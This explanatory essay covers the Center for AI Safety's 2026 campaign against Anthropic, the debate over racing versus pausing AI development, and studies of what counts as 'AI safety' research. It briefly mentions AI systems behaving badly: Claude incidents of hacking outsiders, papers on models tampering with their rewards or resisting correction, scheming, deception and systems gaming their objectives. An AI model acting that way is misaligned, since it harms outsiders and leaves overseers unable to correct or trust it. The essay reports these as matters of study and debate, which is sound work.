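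xAI's Grok 4.7 ranked worst, while Hendrycks was still advising xAI. A model from Anthropic ranked best, seven weeks before the Center declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Neither his role at xAI nor the coming campaign seems to have influenced the ranking.

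## Which camp does the Center belong to now?

The Center still belongs to the catastrophe-focused camp, but in 2026 it turned against those in it who hope to prevent a disaster by building powerful AI more carefully than anyone else. Hendrycks published an essay in September attacking utilitarians at AI companies, and in November the Center organised a public statement against Anthropic. Some AI ethics researchers signed the statement, as did people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

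### Ties to effective altruism

Gorrell reported in a 2024 article that the Center's grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, totaled around $10 million. Hendrycks had earlier held a fellowship from the same funder, and effective altruists often recommended the kind of trading career he turned down. The Center's 2023 statement on extinction was signed by Yudkowsky, Anthropic's leaders, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism.

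Anthropic recruited from the same circle. Carlsmith (2025) describes one such move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. At the end of October 2025 he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. One career is little evidence about a whole company, but it shows how close the Center's main early funder was to Anthropic, which the Center later targeted.

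### "Suicidal Compassion"

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some people at AI companies dream of a universe full of happy AIs and might risk human survival to create it. He published the essay on 9 September in AI Frontiers, the magazine he edits. The essay's keywords include effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters most), Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

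Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, no matter whose it is. If AIs can be happy, their happiness counts too, and computers might one day run far more minds than the Earth could feed. Suppose a utilitarian values a future with only human beings at 1 and a universe of happy AIs at 1,000. A gamble with a 10% chance of the happy AIs and a 90% chance that nobody survives then has an expected value of 100, which is a hundred times the value of a certain human future.

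The best reply comes from utilitarianism itself. Someone who cares about the next billion years has almost no reason to hurry. Waiting ten years loses one part in a hundred million of that future. If rushing adds one percentage point to the chance of ruin, it loses one part in a hundred in expectation, a million times as much. A consistent utilitarian should therefore be among the most cautious people at an AI company. Many effective altruists took up existential risk for roughly this reason.

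But the reply assumes that failure leaves an empty universe. If AIs killed everyone and then lived happily, total happiness might still rise, and some utilitarians wouldn't count that as failure. Hendrycks's warning is strongest in this case. The case also shows that the term "existential risk" had hidden a disagreement, since two people could both want to protect the long-term future but differ over whether it must include humans.

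Whether anyone with power at these companies would make the gamble is a separate question. Anthropic's leaders describe extinction as something to prevent. Shaya Zarkesh, who left the company about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), gives a more ordinary explanation of how good intentions go wrong. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world. If such people think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. This explanation doesn't depend on any view about the happiness of AIs, so it probably applies to more people than Hendrycks's theory does.

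### The MisAnthropic Statement

The statement of 18 November has three sentences and 69 words, about three times the length of the 2023 statement. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else, despite having warned that such AI could concentrate power and that people could lose control of it. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

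The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a different ending, which includes a call to curb Anthropic's political influence. This ending presumably comes from an earlier draft.

The Center led the effort but stayed in the background. *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists about 90 names, with the psychologist Steven Pinker first and Hendrycks last, and only the contact addresses at the bottom link it to the Center. Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. Five days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks put the number above 1,000.

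Anthropic gave its fullest defence a month before the statement. In October, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's former policy counsel, listed nine things he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's warnings about AI, and Amodei answered at length on X. The exchange, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers much of what the Center later alleged.

The Center's first charge was that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre both signed. A leaked 2023 investor pitch mentioned an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". In its 2026 filing for the share sale, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. It added that it might soon reach what its safety policy defines as a dramatic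 acceleration of progress by AI. Yet in September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

Amodei did not deny that Anthropic used AI this way. Calvin's list included Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks and heavy spending on computing power to speed up research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call to slow the frontier. Their timing is a poor defence if the work continues. Hendrycks offered a better defence in 2023 on behalf of company heads who signed the extinction statement. He argued that a company that stops alone only falls behind its competitors.

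The charge about safety pledges is the best supported. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility, which may be true, but a promise that a company can drop when it becomes expensive gives outsiders little assurance. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company still cited the same policy as evidence of its care, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The signatories' word "quietly" is unfair, however, because the change was in the news in February.

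Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It came round to SB 1047 only after amendments it had asked for. Amodei says that it later argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But in October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices and that would have overridden much of state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what it wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on slowing down were too new. Mowshowitz found this worrying, since a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. He thought the draft was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others,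 and not clearly better than passing nothing.

Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have better handled both the draft and a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. The letter had blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. But he also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. He concludes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

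Scott Alexander, who had supported the Center over SB 1047, partly defends Anthropic's leaders. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that heads of AI companies mean their warnings, since many gave the same ones before they had companies. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. These points are a good answer to people who think the warnings are advertising, but they don't help Anthropic much against the Center, which complains that the company believes the warnings and races anyway.

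### What the signatures show

| Signatory | Background | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | President of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded | Nobody should build superintelligence now |
| Guillaume Verdon | Founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos | AI should advance as fast as possible |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Head of Humane Intelligence and an AI ethics researcher | Present harms such as bias need attention |
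| Gary Marcus | Emeritus professor of psychology | Today's language models are unreliable and oversold |
| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Open models should be widely available |
| Thomas Dietterich | Computer scientist who created ImageNet-C with Hendrycks | Learning systems should be robust |

Soares and Verdon want nearly opposite things. Both could sign the text because it contains several separate reasons to object to Anthropic. Someone who fears superintelligence can agree with the clause about escaping human control. An accelerationist or a supporter of open models can agree with the clauses about concentrated power and self-serving rules, and an ethics researcher may recognise the complaint about branding. The coalition's members "disagree on almost everything", Hendrycks said in a statement that Constantin quotes.

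A signature is therefore good evidence that a person distrusts Anthropic, but weak evidence of anything else. The text does not ask for a pause. Hendrycks called for one on the same day, while Verdon would presumably oppose it. Dietterich, who co-created ImageNet-C, may have signed only because he thought the company's claims about safety were misleading, so his signature does not show that he now considers extinction the most important risk.

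People can also attack Anthropic for opposite reasons. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, complains that since its first safety policy Anthropic has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to harm from current systems, such as ordinary errors by chatbots. Anthropic could meet the Center's main demand by abandoning recursive self-improvement without addressing her complaint. She might be pleased if it moved its safety staff from catastrophic risks to everyday errors, but that would alarm Hendrycks.

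The Center has moved closer to its old critics on one point. Émile Torres, who signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", opposes a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. Torres has argued for years that people who dream of vast numbers of happy future minds may come to treat living people as expendable. *Suicidal Compassion* makes a similar charge. Hendrycks and Torres now share this argument as well as an opponent, though they still disagree about how much attention extinction deserves.

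The list leans towards the Center's camp. At least a dozen people on it lead or work for groups that campaign against extinction or loss of control, including PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Only a handful come from AI ethics. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who dismissed talk of extinction in 2023, are not on the list. Neither are Hinton and Bengio, the most eminent signatories of the extinction statement, though any of the four may have signed after the list first appeared.

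### Stop the developers or back the most careful one?

Among people who take extinction risk seriously, the statement intensified an old dispute over whether to oppose every company trying to build superintelligence or help the most responsible one stay ahead.

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". He argues that if Anthropic shows it can build AI responsibly and still make money, other companies will come under pressure to do the same. He says this works far better from the frontier, because a company that has fallen behind sets no example. Anthropic put it more bluntly after the White House accord in September, saying "you can't do safety from second place". This was another item on Calvin's list that Amodei thought the company could have handled better.

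In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum user CA23 (2026) makes a fuller case for the strategy before rejecting it. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. In the plan's favour, CA23 accepts that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's, that commercial success brings influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. The plan is also one of the few that anyone has worked out in full.

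An invented example shows what the two sides need to settle. Suppose a careful company that builds superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 20% chance. If the careful company has one chance in four of getting there first, the overall risk is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

If racing raises its chance of being first to one in two, the risk falls to 15%. But suppose its racing also makes everybody hurry, which adds five points to both figures. The risk is then

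0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20%

which is worse than if the careful company had not raced. A supporter of Anthropic has to believe that it is much safer than its rivals and that its presence does little to speed them up.

The evidence on speed is awkward for Anthropic. According to Zarkesh, the company was first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. According to CA23, Anthropic's lead would probably be less than a month when the time comes to pause. Few research programmes could finish in a month, and if Anthropic paused for longer, a less careful company would overtake it. Hendrycks and Mazeika raised the same doubt in 2022.

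Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US and also signed the statement, goes further in *Anthropic delenda est*. She considers Anthropic the most insidious AI company, though perhaps not the most evil. She argues that it does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and also spreads the idea that superintelligence is safe in the right hands, which nobody knows to be true. This is a better reason for singling out Anthropic than hypocrisy alone, because a reassuring company could weaken support for a pause more than a reckless one. But this effect on public opinion is a guess, and Anthropic's warnings may also have made a slowdown easier to discuss.

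Soares is less certain. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he admits he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because one expects to do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and that Amodei falls short of that standard. When a television interviewer asked in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, although his own head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance above 10% within a decade.

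Aguirre's demand is close to this. He wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and to press for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Pressing for that law is compatible with Amodei's strategy, and Amodei has himself called for the industry to slow down. They disagree about what Anthropic should do before such a law exists.

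## Did people come to count ML safety as part of the catastrophe-focused camp?

People have only partly come to count ML safety as part of the catastrophe-focused camp. Specialist journalists and political analysts now mostly use "AI safety" to mean efforts to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody seems to have measured what the general public understands by it. Researchers still publish plenty of work on accidents, and studies of the field differ on whether that work counts as AI safety. The Center helped to link ML safety with catastrophic risk, mainly among academics, but several other events in 2022 and 2023 also contributed.

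### What "AI safety" has come to mean

The term "AI safety" was still broad in 2021. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, defined it for respondents as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. This definition covers ImageNet-C and doesn't mention extinction. In the survey, 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, though the two surveys may have defined the term differently. As late as 2023, Burden and colleagues used "AI existential safety" for the prevention of extinction-scale disasters, and their addition of "existential" suggests that "AI safety" alone did not yet have that meaning.

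The specialist press now uses the term "AI safety" more narrowly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* is about people who lobby, protest or go on hunger strike against superintelligence, and it treats copyright, jobs and data privacy as issues "beyond existential risk". Another Transformer article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, identifies the field with researchers who worry about existential risk and have built their own intellectual community outside the universities. Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on foggy photographs would not fit that description well.

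No published study seems to have tracked the phrase "AI safety" in ordinary news before or after May 2023, though three studies of AI news come close.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news articles from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, the news associated AI more closely with dangers and risks. The number of articles about AI also rose enormously, which probably mattered more to readers. If a newspaper went from 100 articles about AI a month to 500, and 40% were about danger both before and after, its readers would see 200 articles about danger a month instead of 40.

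For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three readers divided up the 74 and labelled each as about no risk, a concrete short-term risk, or a long-term risk, which included hypothetical and existential threats. From 2022 onwards, coverage of short-term risks grew more than coverage of long-term ones.

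The widest of the three, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covered news from 27 countries. Societal risks came up most often, followed by legal and rights-related risks, which appeared in 32.9% of articles. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risks.

These results count against the idea that extinction crowded everything else out of the news, and they agree with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction. They are weaker evidence about what "AI safety" came to mean. A newspaper could write mostly about bias and jobs and still keep the phrase for its rare articles about extinction, which is what one would expect if the phrase had narrowed in meaning.

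Polls do not help much, because no pollster seems to have asked people what they take "AI safety" to mean. People may not even agree on what "AI" means. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two surveys from 2025. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks, while Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited. Second Raven attributes the difference to what people think "AI" is.

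Official documents differ in what they count as AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is Yoshua Bengio, covers malfunctions and systemic risks as well as malicious use. Its informal reviewers included Hendrycks and Roel Dobbe, who has criticised the accident-focused agenda for leaving out too much of the real world. AI companies' safety policies are narrower. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) write that these policies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold at which racial discrimination would oblige the company to act. The exceptions they name are Nvidia's policy, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers harm in ordinary use.

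California's SB 53 follows the companies in dealing only with catastrophes. Britain and the United States have both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. That suggests the word had become awkward for politicians, though they may have disliked its association with regulation more than with doom.

### How outsiders sort the camps

Two attempts to sort AI politics into camps show where people outside the field place the Center. One was the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a debate at Harvard on 5 November 2025 between what the organisers called accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute spoke for faster progress. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke as a skeptic, someone who rejects both salvation and doomsday stories and looks at how AI deepens inequality. Brian McGrail of the Action Fund spoke as the safetyist.

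The organisers defined safetyists as people who warn that AI could "unleash existential risks". According to McGrail's biography on the same page, the Action Fund aims to reduce risks to national security, the language it had adopted in Washington. Harvard evidently still classified the fund as safetyist despite this change of language.

A year later, Gage (2026) divided American AI politics into six factions in *The AI factions*, a guide published by the Higher Ground Institute, where she is executive director. She lists AI Safety and AI Ethics as separate factions, along with the Tech Right, the AI Populists, the MAGA Populists and the Pragmatists. According to Gage, the AI Safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading companies need binding rules now. She writes that the AI Ethics faction has influence but spent no money on the 2026 midterm elections.

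Gage's guide also shows "safety" being used more broadly. Transformer's database of campaign spending has only two labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". By 6 November, "pro-safety" groups had spent $44.4 million, but that figure includes the AI Populists, who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Gage objects that the two labels hide the real factions. A voter who saw a "pro-safety" advertisement might have been hearing from people worried about extinction, or from teachers' unions and technology workers who wanted to make the industry's money a political liability.

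Gage's AI Safety category described reasonably well what people believed about the danger, but it was a poor predictor of whom they would oppose. Her definition puts both the Center and Anthropic in the AI Safety faction, and she names Anthropic as the faction's main source of money, including $40 million for one political nonprofit. Twelve days after she updated her guide, the Center launched its statement against Anthropic, with signatories from several of her other factions.

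Neither account has an obvious place for a researcher who wants driverless cars to recognise stop signs in the snow. Harvard left that kind of work out of the debate rather than placing it on the safetyists' side, and Gage leaves it out of her account of AI Safety. In politics, then, accident-focused researchers have mostly been overlooked, not counted as part of the catastrophe-focused camp.

### Where studies of the field put accident research

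The evidence about universities is more detailed because several teams have sorted papers into categories. Their results depend heavily on where they set the boundaries between those categories.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) set out to show that AI safety is much wider than existential risk. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed up references from 11 influential papers. These included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the paper that introduced Hendrycks's ETHICS test. They kept 383 of about 2,800 candidates, selecting papers that cited a clear need for safe AI as their motivation and had lessons beyond a single application.

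They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data. Its leading examples, chosen by number of citations, were Hendrycks and Gimpel's detection baseline and Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C. The next largest group was about a lack of monitoring. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and included papers on machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and a few that discussed existential risk directly.

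This is good evidence that a large accident-focused literature existed and that its contributors described their work as making AI safe. But the breadth is partly a result of the search, because searching for the word "robust" turns up papers about robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the writing on catastrophe appears. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, too early to show how the field changed after the extinction statement.

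Roytburg and Miller studied people as well as papers. They took the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, using a list of keywords and then a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Each paper got a score:

score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and counted as mixed, while one that matched only safety keywords scored 1. The safety keywords included "distributional shift" and "out-of-distribution" as well as "existential risk" and "AI arms race", so a paper about unfamiliar photographs and a paper about human extinction could both score 1.

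Roytburg and Miller then looked at co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because each collaboration between camps counts against both camps' figures but only once in the total. About 17% of collaborations were between camps. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to camp, about half would have been.

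But the gap may be smaller than it looks. The calculation has no separate category for authors who publish on both sides, although they make up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned each to one camp. Leaving them out would make the gap look wider than it is.

Their claim that the link between the camps depends on a few people also needs a caveat. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes from one camp to the other, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most research networks probably depend on a few prolific people in this way. Within five steps, an ethics researcher could also reach a larger share of safety researchers (16.9%) than of other ethics researchers (15.0%).

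The study itself counts ML safety as part of the catastrophe-focused camp, though it could have tested whether others do. Its abstract describes the safety camp as centred on deceptive AI and existential risk, while its keywords put robustness in the same camp. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that people who study distributional shift are part of the movement to prevent extinction.

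*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach. It studies the community that grew up around existential risk rather than counting papers, and defines this "AI safety epistemic community" by its members' shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It treats the ethics camp as a separate group, which it does not study.

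By this definition, someone who tests image classifiers in fog belongs to the community only if they share its ideas. That makes the study the best of these for understanding how the catastrophe-focused camp works. It is less useful as a guide to who does safety research, because it uses a term for the camp that people outside the camp also use.

Silva and Oduro, who have the largest collection of papers, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. They deliberately adopted the AI companies' narrow definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put robustness for image classifiers in a separate category, reliability. By their count, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) and overtook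 ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. A second model's labels matched almost all of the first's, but matched much less often on whether safety was a main aim of a paper, so the totals are approximate.

| Study | What it treats as AI safety | Is a paper on foggy photographs included? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Making systems robust, trustworthy and true to their operators' intentions | Yes |
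| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Papers about safe, robust or aligned AI that state a need for safety | Yes, as a leading example |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers that match keywords from "distributional shift" to "existential risk" | Yes |
| *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* | A community with shared ideas about existential risk and doing good | Only if its authors share those ideas |
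| Silva and Oduro | Work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | No |

Even under the narrow definition, few papers had catastrophe as their main subject. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro found this surprising because the field's researchers justify their work by the risk of catastrophe.

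The figure probably understates how often fear of catastrophe motivates the research. Each paper could have only one main topic, and many people study interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive AI. Silva and Oduro also excluded workshops, preprints and company reports, where research on dangerous capabilities often appears. Still, the figure suggests that most researchers whom the companies' definition would place in AI safety work mainly on technical problems that would matter even if nobody feared extinction.

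Some of the growth also comes from the definition, which classes research on attacking image classifiers as reliability and research on attacking language models as safety. A researcher who switched from the first to the second after ChatGPT appeared would be counted as joining AI safety, even with no change of motive. Many researchers did switch, including the Center's own.

### Whose word is "safety"?

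Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want AI safety to join the older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. They think tying the term to existential risk may put off researchers who come to safety from elsewhere, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. These effects are plausible, but a count of research topics cannot show that any of them has happened.

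Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a safety engineer by background, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. When the company weakened its safety policy in February 2026, she said it was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She was using "safety" as engineers do, and in that sense a company that neglects ordinary errors was never very safe, however much it worried about catastrophe.

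Deborah Raji and Dobbe raised a different objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They thought the accident-focused agenda was too narrow because it focused on faults in a system's design and paid too little attention to the people and institutions around it. Their criticism doesn't depend on any link between AI safety and extinction. Accident-focused researchers can therefore face criticism from two groups, one that wants them to consider extinction and another that wants them to consider the people and institutions around AI systems, such as hospital managers and police forces.

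Silva and Oduro take the complaint furthest. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all human beings. They think the definition of AI safety does something similar, because it determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct.

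Of the 2,182 papers classified as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because their rules put most research on social bias in the ethics category. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

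Some of these papers were about the side effects of safety measures. For instance, a filter meant to remove abusive language may work badly for people who write in African American English. An engineer would normally call that a failure of the safety device, but the researchers who found such failures presented them as ethics. This is good evidence that the division in vocabulary affects what people think of as safety research.

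It is harder to say whether anybody took over the word "safety." Engineers used the word first, but people who worried about existential risk had been calling their own subject "AI safety" for years before 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces that worry to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that capable machines might come to dominate people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that some safety researchers today define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, while others regard it as a branch of safety engineering.

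Accident-focused researchers also gained something from the association. In 2022 the ML Safety Newsletter devoted a special issue to prizes, including one for detecting trojans and one for estimating uncertainty (getting a model to report how sure it is). Hendrycks and others had studied both as ordinary reliability problems. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measured the benefit of field-building programmes in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". By that measure, a year of good research on trojans is valuable even if the researcher has never considered extinction.

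The effect may have been considerable. In 2024 the computing cluster run by the Center, a single charity, supported 77 new papers. Silva and Oduro counted 580 safety papers that year at the ten conferences they studied. If all 77 had been among those 580, they would have made up about one in eight. The true share must be lower, because some of the 77 were on other subjects or appeared elsewhere.

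The money often came with encouragement to discuss existential risk, though. The Center's 2022 workshop paid extra for explaining how one's work related to it. A researcher could take the prize without changing their experiments and find that colleagues now associated the subject with a cause the researcher didn't share. That seems fair to those who knew this could happen, but it was less fair to others in the field who had received nothing and had to explain at conferences that they were not predicting a catastrophe.

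### Did the Center cause the change?

The extinction statement is the most obvious reason people might have come to count ML safety as part of the catastrophe-focused camp, since it got more attention than anything else the Center has done. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it as an example of treating existential risk as the defining feature of AI safety. However, they also cite Wikipedia and a training website for the same point, and the word "safety" appeared only in the name of the organisation that published the statement, not in its text.

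Some of the change came before the statement of 30 May 2023, which suggests that the statement was not the main cause. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* dates the community's entry into the mainstream to 2022 and gives part of the credit to Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. His FTX Future Fund paid for many of the organisations, research projects and media that spread the community's ideas, until his exchange went bankrupt. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made far more people interested in such organisations' ideas.

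Bruinsma and colleagues link the media's interest in extinction to the pause letter of March 2023. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* blames effective altruism and the rationalist movement, an overlapping community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, for this interest. Its main example is a June 2023 TIME cover with the words "The End of Humanity". The cover came out just after the Center's statement, but also soon after the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google. These events all happened within about three months, and no study of the news is detailed enough to separate their effects.

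Governments and companies then adopted the narrower meaning officially. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and several countries founded AI safety institutes. AI companies published safety policies built around catastrophic risks. The statement may have encouraged some of this, since Rishi Sunak had shared it, but governments were also responding to the same chatbots and famous scientists as everyone else. The companies had their own reasons for writing policies about future dangers, which constrained their current products less than rules about everyday errors would have.

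The conference papers fit this account. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Researchers submit papers months in advance, so most of those from 2023 probably predate the statement and most from 2024 came after it. But the most common topics after interpretability were red-teaming and alignment training, which researchers mostly carry out on language models. The arrival of good chatbots is a simpler explanation for that work than the statement. The statement may still have made it more respectable to call the work "safety".

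The Center's influence is easier to trace among academics, where it began before 2023. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* used "ML safety" as an umbrella term for robustness, monitoring and alignment. The organisers justified some of the older subjects by their use in guarding against dangers from advanced AI. For example, interpretability might reveal an advanced system's goals, and anomaly detection had helped to catch systems that gamed their objectives. Attendees did not have to believe that AI could cause extinction, but the workshop presented robustness to fog, trojans and runaway AI as parts of one subject. Hendrycks had set out in 2021 to bring these problems together in this way.

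Some of the studies that classify the field also rely on the Center's publications. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety keywords partly from *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the Center's textbook, and counted robustness as part of the safety camp. Silva and Oduro excluded the robustness of image classifiers. They cited *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as an example of the older usage and "Safetywashing" to support separating general gains in reliability from safety. Hendrycks was an author of all three works, so his own writing helped to justify both counting his early research as AI safety and leaving it out.
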